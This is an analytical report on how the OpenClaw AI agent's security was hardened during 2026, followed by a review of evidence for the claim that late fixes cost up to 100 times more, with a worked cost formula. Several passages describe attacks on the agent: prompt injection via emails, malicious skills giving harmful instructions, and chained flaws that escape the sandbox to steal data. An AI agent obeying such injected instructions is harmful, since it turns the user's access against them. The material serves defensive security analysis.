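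OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw quickly. The control page now asks the user to confirm before it connects to a new gateway address. *Phase 3 — Security*, an independent setup guide by it-huset, lists 2026.1.29 as the first safe version. That version came out before depthfirst published its account of the flaw on 1 February. The fix is an approval gate, so it relies on the user to notice an unfamiliar address.

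### The hardening that followed

The announcement of the new name already listed 34 security-related commits. Over the next three months the developers made these changes, among others:

- **Third-party skills, early February:** OpenClaw began scanning every skill in its marketplace, ClawHub, for malware.
- **Files, version 2026.2.16:** The developers closed a way for agents to leave their workspace folder through relative file paths, and restricted skills to installing files inside it.
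- **Authentication, version 2026.2.19:** The gateway began generating an access token if the user hadn't configured authentication. Until then, a careless user could presumably run it without one.
- **Browser isolation, version 2026.2.21:** The developers turned Chromium's own sandbox back on inside OpenClaw's sandboxed browser.
- **Network isolation, by version 2026.2.23:** OpenClaw stopped a sandbox from sharing the host computer's network.
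- **Command isolation, version 2026.4.22:** The developers fixed four flaws that an attacker could combine to get out of one type of sandbox.

Unless the user turns on the sandbox, shell commands can still write outside the workspace despite the file restriction.

Skills needed attention because attackers were already using them. A skill runs with the agent's access to the user's tools and data. On 1 February the security firm Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from one campaign, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. TechInformed reports that another firm, Snyk, found critical flaws that exposed credentials in 283 of 3,984 skills. A skill can expose credentials through carelessness alone, so Snyk's figure doesn't show that malicious skills became rarer.

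The new check uses VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. When someone publishes a skill, VirusTotal compares the skill with files it has analyzed before. If the skill is new, a language model reads its instructions and scripts and assesses what the code does. OpenClaw approves harmless skills automatically, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

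Scanning was easy to add late because it doesn't break legitimate skills, apart from the occasional false alarm. Restricting what skills can access would have been much more disruptive, as Mozilla found with Firefox's add-ons. But a malicious skill that passes the scan has the same access as it would without scanning, and OpenClaw acknowledged in its announcement that a skill can give an agent harmful instructions in plain language that no virus signature will match.

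### Flaws in the sandbox itself

OpenClaw's optional sandbox included a container with a Chromium browser, so that the agent could visit web pages without exposing the rest of the computer. But the container started Chromium without the browser's own sandbox, a layer of isolation that Google built into Chrome in 2008. As GCVE's *GHSA-43X4-G22P-3HRQ* (2026) explains, an attacker who took over the part of Chromium that processes web pages no longer had to escape the browser's sandbox as well as the container.

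The developers had probably done this because Chromium's sandbox often fails to start inside a container. In version 2026.2.21 they turned the sandbox on by default, and OpenClaw's changelog describes a setting for users who still need it off.

The published scores don't make clear how dangerous this flaw was. GCVE's *CVE-2026-32046* (2026) records a severity of 5.3 out of 10 from VulnCheck, the company that registered the flaw, and 9.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The lower score is for an attacker who already has some access to the computer, and the higher score is for an attacker anywhere on the network with no access. The higher score seems exaggerated, because an attacker would first need a working exploit for a separate bug in Chromium. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 23 March.

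Other parts of the sandbox also needed repairs. The window for watching the sandboxed browser had no password, according to OSV's *GHSA-25gx-x37c-7pph* (2026). A later flaw in the same feature exposed the credentials for controlling the browser session. OSV's *GHSA-92jp-89mq-4374* (2026) lists it as affecting versions from 2026.2.21, the release that had just fixed Chromium. The network restriction blocked the host's network but still let a sandbox join another container's network, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026).

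The four flaws fixed in April were more serious. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) shows that an attacker who already had code running in the sandbox, perhaps through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection, could combine them to steal data and take control of the agent. Two were timing errors, in which a file's location could change between the software checking it and using it. One of these let an attacker write outside the sandbox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026). The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* places the flaws in OpenClaw's MCP component and its support for a sandbox called OpenShell. The developers fixed them by updating OpenClaw, so the errors were probably in the project's own connecting code. The weak point in Cowork had also been custom code, in that case Anthropic's filter.

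Most of these flaws only weakened a protection that users without the sandbox never had, but the unprotected viewing window gave attackers a new target. A user was probably still safer with the sandbox than without it, though someone who trusted it enough to connect a bank account or run unfamiliar skills could have ended up worse off.

### How many gateways were exposed

Published counts of OpenClaw servers on the public internet differ widely. Cyera's report from 15 May gives about 65,000 from the search engine Shodan and about 180,000 from ZoomEye, a similar service. Both counts appear in the same report, so growth can't explain the nearly threefold difference. The search engines may detect OpenClaw by different signs or keep old records for different lengths of time.

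These figures show that tens of thousands of gateways were reachable from outside, even though gateways on ordinary computers accepted only local connections by default. Some owners had presumably changed the setting to use their agent from elsewhere, and some had rented a server for it. The figures don't show how many installations were vulnerable or hacked, since a public gateway may require a token and be fully updated.

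### The defaults now

By autumn 2026, OpenClaw was much better at controlling who could reach the agent, but it had done less to limit what the agent itself could access by default.

| Safeguard | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network access to the gateway | Local computer only | Local computer only, except in container images |
| Gateway login | Depended on the user's configuration | Token generated automatically |
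| Direct messages from strangers | Pairing required on the main chat apps | Pairing required on most chat apps |
| Malware scan of marketplace skills | No | Yes |
| Approval before dangerous commands | On | Off |
| Sandbox for commands | Off | Off |

OpenClaw's *Security* calls these defaults conservative, which is fair for the first four rows. But OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that commands run directly on the gateway's computer without prompts unless the user configures something stricter. If depthfirst described the January version correctly, OpenClaw has since removed an approval gate from its defaults.

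The developers justify this by describing OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. They recommend separate gateways and credentials for people who don't trust each other. Their reasoning makes sense for the operator, since there is little point in protecting people from their own commands. But it doesn't cover prompt injection, where a trustworthy operator's agent reads an email that contains an attacker's instructions.

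Users who turn on the sandbox now get a fairly strict one. The standard container has no network access, can't change its own system files and runs without administrator rights. A command that is supposed to run in a sandbox fails if none is available, whereas Claude Code by default runs it without one.

Operators can also isolate OpenClaw from outside with NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs the agent in OpenShell under a policy file that restricts files and network traffic. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) explains that the operator has to approve any address that isn't on the allowed list. The default list includes GitHub and Telegram, where an attacker can also have an account, so it leaves the kind of gap that let files out of Cowork. OpenAI, which Steinberger joined in February, describes running persistent agents like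 OpenClaw with Codex's sandbox, Auto-review and an identity for the agent.

### When stronger defaults should have come

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that agents of this kind are insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, independent action, add-ons and privileged access to a computer in one loop. Steinberger could reply that people wanted OpenClaw because of this combination. An agent in a container with no network can't find a receipt in someone's email and send the answer to their brother, a use the project now advertises.

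He also had very little help. Fortune (2026) reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman he had been acting as his own legal and security team and had nearly deleted the project. Hardly any weekend projects attract 100,000 stars in two months, so if every programmer built a sandbox before sharing an experiment, most of that work would protect nobody.

Requiring a full sandbox as soon as an agent stores its first credential is therefore too early. OpenClaw stored one almost immediately, since a WhatsApp relay needs access to a WhatsApp account. But the account was Steinberger's own, and he knew what his program could do with it.

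The first outside user is a better trigger, because that person depends on defaults that somebody else chose. The maintainer of an open-source project can't tell when that user arrives, since people can download the code without contacting him, but he does know when he publishes installation instructions. The security guide from early December suggests that Steinberger already expected other people to run the agent, so that was a reasonable time to require a token.

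A public installation also runs on somebody else's computer, but the software can detect that it is public. OpenClaw now refuses connections from other computers unless a login is working. This check doesn't inconvenience users who keep the gateway local, and it doesn't require the maintainer to predict the project's popularity. Steinberger could probably have added it in the first few weeks.

The sandbox was a harder decision. It needs extra software, and many users would have turned off a badly fitting one, as Java's developers did with their permission system. One person couldn't easily have solved that during the rush of late January. But he could have offered the sandbox as a choice during setup, since newcomers had no workflows for it to break.

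This defense became weaker as the project grew. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, had 933 contributors. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports that the team spent nearly seven weeks on the release, partly to avoid breaking existing installations, after shipping 106 releases in the previous 230 days. The team also redesigned setup for new users, moving much of the configuration out of it so that they could reach their first conversation sooner. The developers could have turned the sandbox on for new users without changing anyone else's settings.

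## What it costs to add safeguards later

People who advise building security in early often say that fixing a problem after release costs up to 100 times as much as fixing it during design. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) gives a range of 10–100 times for a vulnerability found after deployment instead of during coding. If the upper figure applied to a missing sandbox, one that takes a week to build into a prototype would take almost two years to add once the product had users, and hardly any team could justify waiting.

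The figure is about fifty years old and describes the cost of correcting mistakes. Adding a sandbox to a finished product is a different kind of job, so even a reliable figure would be only a rough guide to the cost.

### Where the 100-times figure comes from

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for the evidence behind the claim. Nearly every citation it found led back to Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American company TRW, through his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or his related work. Boehm had first reported the effect in a 1976 paper.

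Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, presents the chart that made the claim famous. It plots the relative cost of correcting an error against the phase when it is found, from requirements (deciding what the software should do) through design, coding and testing to operation. The data came from TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs. Boehm argues that costs rise because later work builds on earlier work. If nobody notices a mistake in the requirements until testing, developers have to redo and retest the design, code, documentation and training material that depend on it.

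That reasoning is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to check. Menzies and colleagues note that the original data points aren't published, and that it's unclear in two of the source papers whether "cost" means working time or money. The projects also date from the era of punch cards, when changing a program took much more work.

Boehm himself qualified the figure. His 1983 chart has a separate line for smaller projects, which shows costs rising less steeply. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Basili write that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, and say they added "often" deliberately. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio closer to 5 to 1. Even in large critical systems, they write, good architecture can reduce the ratio by confining most fixes to small, separate parts of the code.

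People who cite the number rarely include these qualifications. McConnell (2001) cites a range of 50–200 times from a 1988 paper that Boehm co-wrote, and offers 10–100 times as a rule of thumb. Wilson (2021), who had taught the rising curve for over twenty years, checked four undergraduate textbooks after reading the study by Menzies and colleagues. All four taught that costs increase exponentially.

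### The chart credited to IBM

Many articles credit the claim to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" rather than to Boehm. In that version, an error that costs 1 unit to fix during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release.

Laurent Bossavit, who investigates weak evidence in software engineering, traced these ratios in research notes titled *Rubric*. He found them in a popular textbook by Roger Pressman, who cites 1981 course notes from an internal IBM training program. Bossavit found no project data behind the notes. If any data exist, they are from 1981 or earlier. Berry, in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, also looked for the original study and got no further than Pressman's citation.

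The newsletter Computer Things (2021) concludes that the study doesn't exist and that the chart is, as far as anybody knows, made up. It seems right about the study, but calling the chart made up goes a little further than the evidence, since an instructor may have taken the ratios from real projects that nobody can now identify. Either way, the ratios can't support a decision today.

People also copied the claim without checking whether it made sense. Bossavit found a sentence in a 2006 web article that compares errors found "after product release" with errors found in the maintenance phase, as if maintenance came before release. The article's own chart contradicts the sentence, but about 130 web pages and nine scholarly articles contained the same wording.

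A second well-known chart has similar problems. In *Diseased disciplines*, Bossavit describes how authors cite a 1999 presentation by Robert Grady as evidence that requirements errors cost more to fix the later they are found. But Grady's chart compares only errors found after release, grouped by when developers made them. In an earlier article, apparently about the same research, Grady had written that the study lacked accurate records of fix times and used averages from other studies.

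### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Most were small or medium-sized, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. The software included banking systems, consumer applications and medical devices.

The researchers measured delay in phases rather than days, so an issue is delayed if developers introduce it in one phase and resolve it in a later one. The delayed issue effect holds only if late issues are "very much" harder to resolve, which the researchers define as taking more effort in the later phase than in all the earlier phases combined. For example, if fixing a certain kind of mistake takes 10 minutes in requirements, 12 in design and 15 in coding, it would have to take more than 37 minutes in testing to meet the definition.

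Developers timed their work with a stopwatch tool, leaving out interruptions. The researchers estimated the effort per defect by dividing the total time for a review, inspection or test, including finding, fixing and checking, by the number of defects. If three people spend half an hour in a review and find nine defects, the total is 90 minutes, or 10 minutes per defect.

This method counts the work of finding defects, which a log of repair time would leave out. But it also hides the differences between defects. If eight of those nine defects were spelling mistakes and the ninth was a serious design error, each would still count as 10 minutes. About a quarter of the fixes in the data were simple documentation changes.

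The median times, in minutes, were:

| When developers introduced the issue | Fixed at an early review or inspection | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of the increases in this table was statistically significant. The only significant increase in median fix time was for issues introduced during planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing (tests of individual pieces of code). The researchers also looked at the slowest tenth of fixes, since medians don't show whether a few fixes took much longer. The largest increase among these was threefold, from 42 to 126 minutes, for requirements issues fixed in system testing.

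Delay may still make issues take longer to resolve. Requirements issues took about two and a half times as long in integration testing as in the first review, and the times varied so much that the study could easily have missed a real doubling. The results do make a typical 100-fold increase in resolution time during development very hard to believe, at least for projects like these.

All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a development method with personal checklists, peer inspections and a trained coach for each team. These teams removed 44% of defects before coding, so they may have had fewer deeply buried mistakes than less disciplined teams. Two of the four researchers disclosed that they worked for the institute that developed the method. The researchers argue that the method mainly records work and doesn't change it much, but they don't claim that their results apply to projects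 using other methods.

The data also stop at delivery, while the 100-times claim is mostly about what happens afterward. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported increases of 40 times or more well before delivery, and that they found no such increase in their own data. This is a good argument against the old curve, but it doesn't show what happens once customers have the software.

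In a later analysis, *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Jones examined about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and found that the time to fix them grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making and finding the mistake. A defect found four phases later would take about twice as long to fix as one found in the next phase. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would require 10,000 phases. But the project isn't an independent check on the 171 projects, because its developers also used the Team Software Process (Jones and Nichols, 2021, *The CESAW dataset*).

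### Why the older figures disagree

The earlier results reviewed by Menzies and colleagues vary widely. At workshops with industry experts, participants from IBM and Toshiba reported that defects in large projects cost 117 and 137 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they didn't provide the raw data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, by contrast, certain noncritical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

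A million-line missile defense system falls between these extremes. Changes to its design, including its architecture, took about twice the effort of changes to the code and tests, and the cost of fixes rose only slowly during coding and testing. Boehm credited a process that removed the main architectural risks early. This example contradicts the steep curve but still supports early work on the overall structure.

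Some newer figures do show large increases. Berry's table includes a 2016 source in which a requirements error cost 6.7 times as much to fix in testing, and a 2017 source with a median of 27 times by the last phase it lists. However, Berry uses a factor of ten for the cost of correcting a requirements error during coding, which is the median of an older NASA table. Menzies and colleagues had checked the nine rows of that table and found real data from multiple projects behind only one, Boehm's 1981 book. Several others were invented examples.

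Comparing the costs of early and late fixes also doesn't show how delay changes the cost of fixing a particular mistake. A commenter on *Diseased disciplines* points out that bugs tend to stay hidden longer in complicated code, where they would have been expensive to fix from the start. To measure the effect of delay, researchers would need to compare similar mistakes that differ mainly in when somebody found them.

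Computer Things tentatively concludes that some problems cost more to fix when found late, though it acknowledges that the evidence is indirect. It cites an analysis by Dewayne Perry in which the bugs that took six days or more to fix included unwanted interactions between features and poor overall system performance. These are design problems, as a missing security boundary usually is, so the average fix for a coding error is probably the wrong comparison for adding a sandbox later.

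### Security flaws at SAP

For *Factors Impacting the Effort Required to Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), ben Othmane, Chehrazi and colleagues interviewed 12 security experts at the business software company SAP and collected 65 factors that affect how long a vulnerability takes to fix. Besides the vulnerability itself, these included the structure of the software, the quality of its documentation, the developers' expertise and how well different groups worked together.

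A follow-up, *Time for Addressing Software Security Issues* (ben Othmane, Chehrazi and colleagues, 2017), used SAP's own records to build three machine-learning models that predict how long a fix will take. The type of vulnerability mattered less than people had believed. The time depended more on the component containing the flaw, the project, the group fixing it and how close the release date was.

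The last factor, the distance to the next release, is different from the time since somebody introduced the flaw, so it doesn't support the rising curve. A deadline might also speed developers up just as easily as slow them down. The more useful finding for an agent team is that the cost varies so much with the component and the people. A team that has already changed its own permission checks or network code a few times can probably estimate the cost better from that experience than from any ratio from other companies.

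### Fixing a mistake and taking away access

All of these studies measure bug fixes. Hardly anyone objects when a developer corrects a wrong date in an app, but adding a sandbox late takes away something that worked. People may want it back, as some Replit users did with their single database.

Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, observed that once an organization starts using a program, its staff develop ways of working around the program's deficiencies. Boehm thought this inertia was why developers generally couldn't release a rough first version and then refine it. Access that an agent shouldn't have is also a deficiency, but people like having it, so they have even less reason to give it up.

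A developer's time records also leave out the work that a retrofit creates for other people. Mozilla's time logs, for example, wouldn't have included the hours that Firefox's add-on developers spent rewriting their add-ons. Retrofits are also often incomplete. A team may avoid months of work by letting old tools run outside the new sandbox, and its recorded effort would then be small because it left some of the risk in place.

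Adding a safeguard later doesn't always cost more than the studies of defects suggest. Anthropic's fix to Cowork's egress control, for example, seems to have disrupted hardly anyone. The cost depends on how many people and programs use the access being restricted, and counting the phases between a mistake and its repair doesn't measure that.

*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) suggests that late corrections cost most when an error has become part of the architecture, contracts or data already in use, but presents this as a judgement, not a measured result. Menzies and colleagues also suggest, without measuring it, that the old effect may still hold for basic architecture. They compare the design of an aircraft carrier with the software for its radar displays, which developers can change much more freely once the surrounding structure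 is settled.

Even basic measurements are missing in related areas. Third Bit's *Time Spent on Hardening* (2025) reports that a dozen software researchers knew of no study measuring how much time developers spend on code that detects and handles errors, although this would be fairly easy to measure.

Measuring the effects of adding a sandbox late would be harder. Researchers would need to find similar products that got the same control at different times, then compare the hours spent on it inside and outside each company and the exceptions that remained. The cases in this history don't allow that comparison. Site Isolation took Google five years, but there is no equivalent Chrome that had it from the start, and no equivalent Codex that launched with a Windows sandbox.

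### A formula for deciding

Without a reliable general figure, a team can estimate its own costs. Building a control now is the cheaper choice if

**e + d < p × r + L**

All five quantities describe one control in one product:

- **e** is the cost of building the control now.
- **d** is the cost of slower learning, such as time spent working out why the sandbox blocked a harmless experiment.
- **p** is the probability that the product survives long enough to need the control.
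- **r** is the full cost of adding the control later, including the work it makes for users and outside developers.
- **L** is the expected loss from incidents that the control would have prevented in the meantime.

Building safeguards at the start costs the team money even if the product fails. A team that waits pays for a retrofit only if the product survives, but it risks an incident from the first day.

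The case for waiting depends mostly on d and p. Boehm and Basili accept that some rework is unavoidable, because people find out what they need by using prototypes, and think small noncritical systems can be built more efficiently that way. Jones adds that catching mistakes early has its own cost. Some people won't read a requirements document but will try a running program, and some problems appear only when the parts run together. Developers will learn less from a prototype that can't reach anything interesting.

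Java's little-used permission system suggests that e, on the left side, should also include the upkeep of a control while the team could have done without it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A small team is prototyping an agent that sorts support emails and drafts replies. The team is considering a sandbox that limits the agent's file and network access, and it measures everything in engineer-weeks (one engineer's work for a week).

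Building the sandbox now would take 4 weeks and slow the team's experiments by the equivalent of 2 weeks. Adding it later would take 12 weeks. The team estimates that the product has a 30% chance of surviving. Because the agent handles only made-up emails for now, the team expects a 10% chance of an incident that would take 10 weeks to clean up, so L is 0.1 × 10 = 1 week.

- Building now costs 4 + 2 = 6 weeks.
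- Waiting costs 0.3 × 12 + 1 = 4.6 weeks.

Waiting takes less time on average. The retrofit would take three times as long as building the sandbox now, but in seven cases out of ten the team would never have to do it.

Then the team connects the agent to a live inbox containing customers' names, addresses and complaints. Suppose the chance of an incident stays at 10% but the damage rises to 50 weeks of work. L is now 0.1 × 50 = 5. Waiting would take an average of 0.3 × 12 + 5 = 8.6 weeks of work, compared with the same 6 for building now, so the team should build the sandbox first.

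Having real customers would probably raise p as well, because a product that people already use is more likely to survive. If p rose to 0.8, the figure for waiting would be 14.6 weeks.

The first result changes, even without any customer data, if the team uses an existing container system instead of writing its own sandbox and e falls from 4 weeks to 1. The total for building now is then 3 weeks, compared with 4.6 for waiting. The existing container would also make a later retrofit easier, but perhaps not by much, since most of that work would be moving people's established workflows into it. Even if r fell from 12 weeks to 9, the total for waiting would be 3.7 weeks.

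The remaining week would be spent choosing which folders the agent can reach, keeping credentials outside the container and deciding which network addresses to allow. If the container didn't suit the work, the saving could disappear. With e at 1 but d at 4, building now would take 5 weeks, and waiting would again take slightly less time, at 4.6 weeks.

The original example also shows how much depends on the disputed multiplier. Keeping e at 4, d at 2, p at 0.3 and L at 1, and changing only the cost of the retrofit, gives:

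| Retrofit cost compared with building now | r, in weeks | Cost of waiting, in weeks | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 3.4 | Wait |
| 3 times | 12 | 4.6 | Wait |
| 5 times | 20 | 7 | Build now |
| 100 times | 400 | 121 | Build now |

The answer changes when adding the control later takes a little over 4 times as much work as building it now. Someone who believed the 100-times figure would build almost every control immediately, even for products with very little chance of surviving. Waiting would be better here if the increase were two- or threefold, as Menzies and colleagues found for some issues, but building now would be better if it were about fivefold, as Boehm and Basili estimated for small systems. None of these ratios comes from work on sandboxes, and the team's guess about survival is no more reliable. At the original r of 12 weeks, raising p from 30% to 42% would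 reverse the answer.

L needs particular care because an average can hide a rare disaster. A 10% chance of losing 50 weeks and a 1% chance of losing 500 both give an L of 5, but the second loss might close the company. The team may also count only its own cleanup work and leave out harm to others, such as a customer whose address leaks, in which case it will wait too long to add safeguards.

The estimate for r also goes out of date, because people keep building on the access they have, as they did with Replit's shared databases. A team that decides to wait should recalculate before it lets in outside users, add-ons or real data, while r is still close to e.
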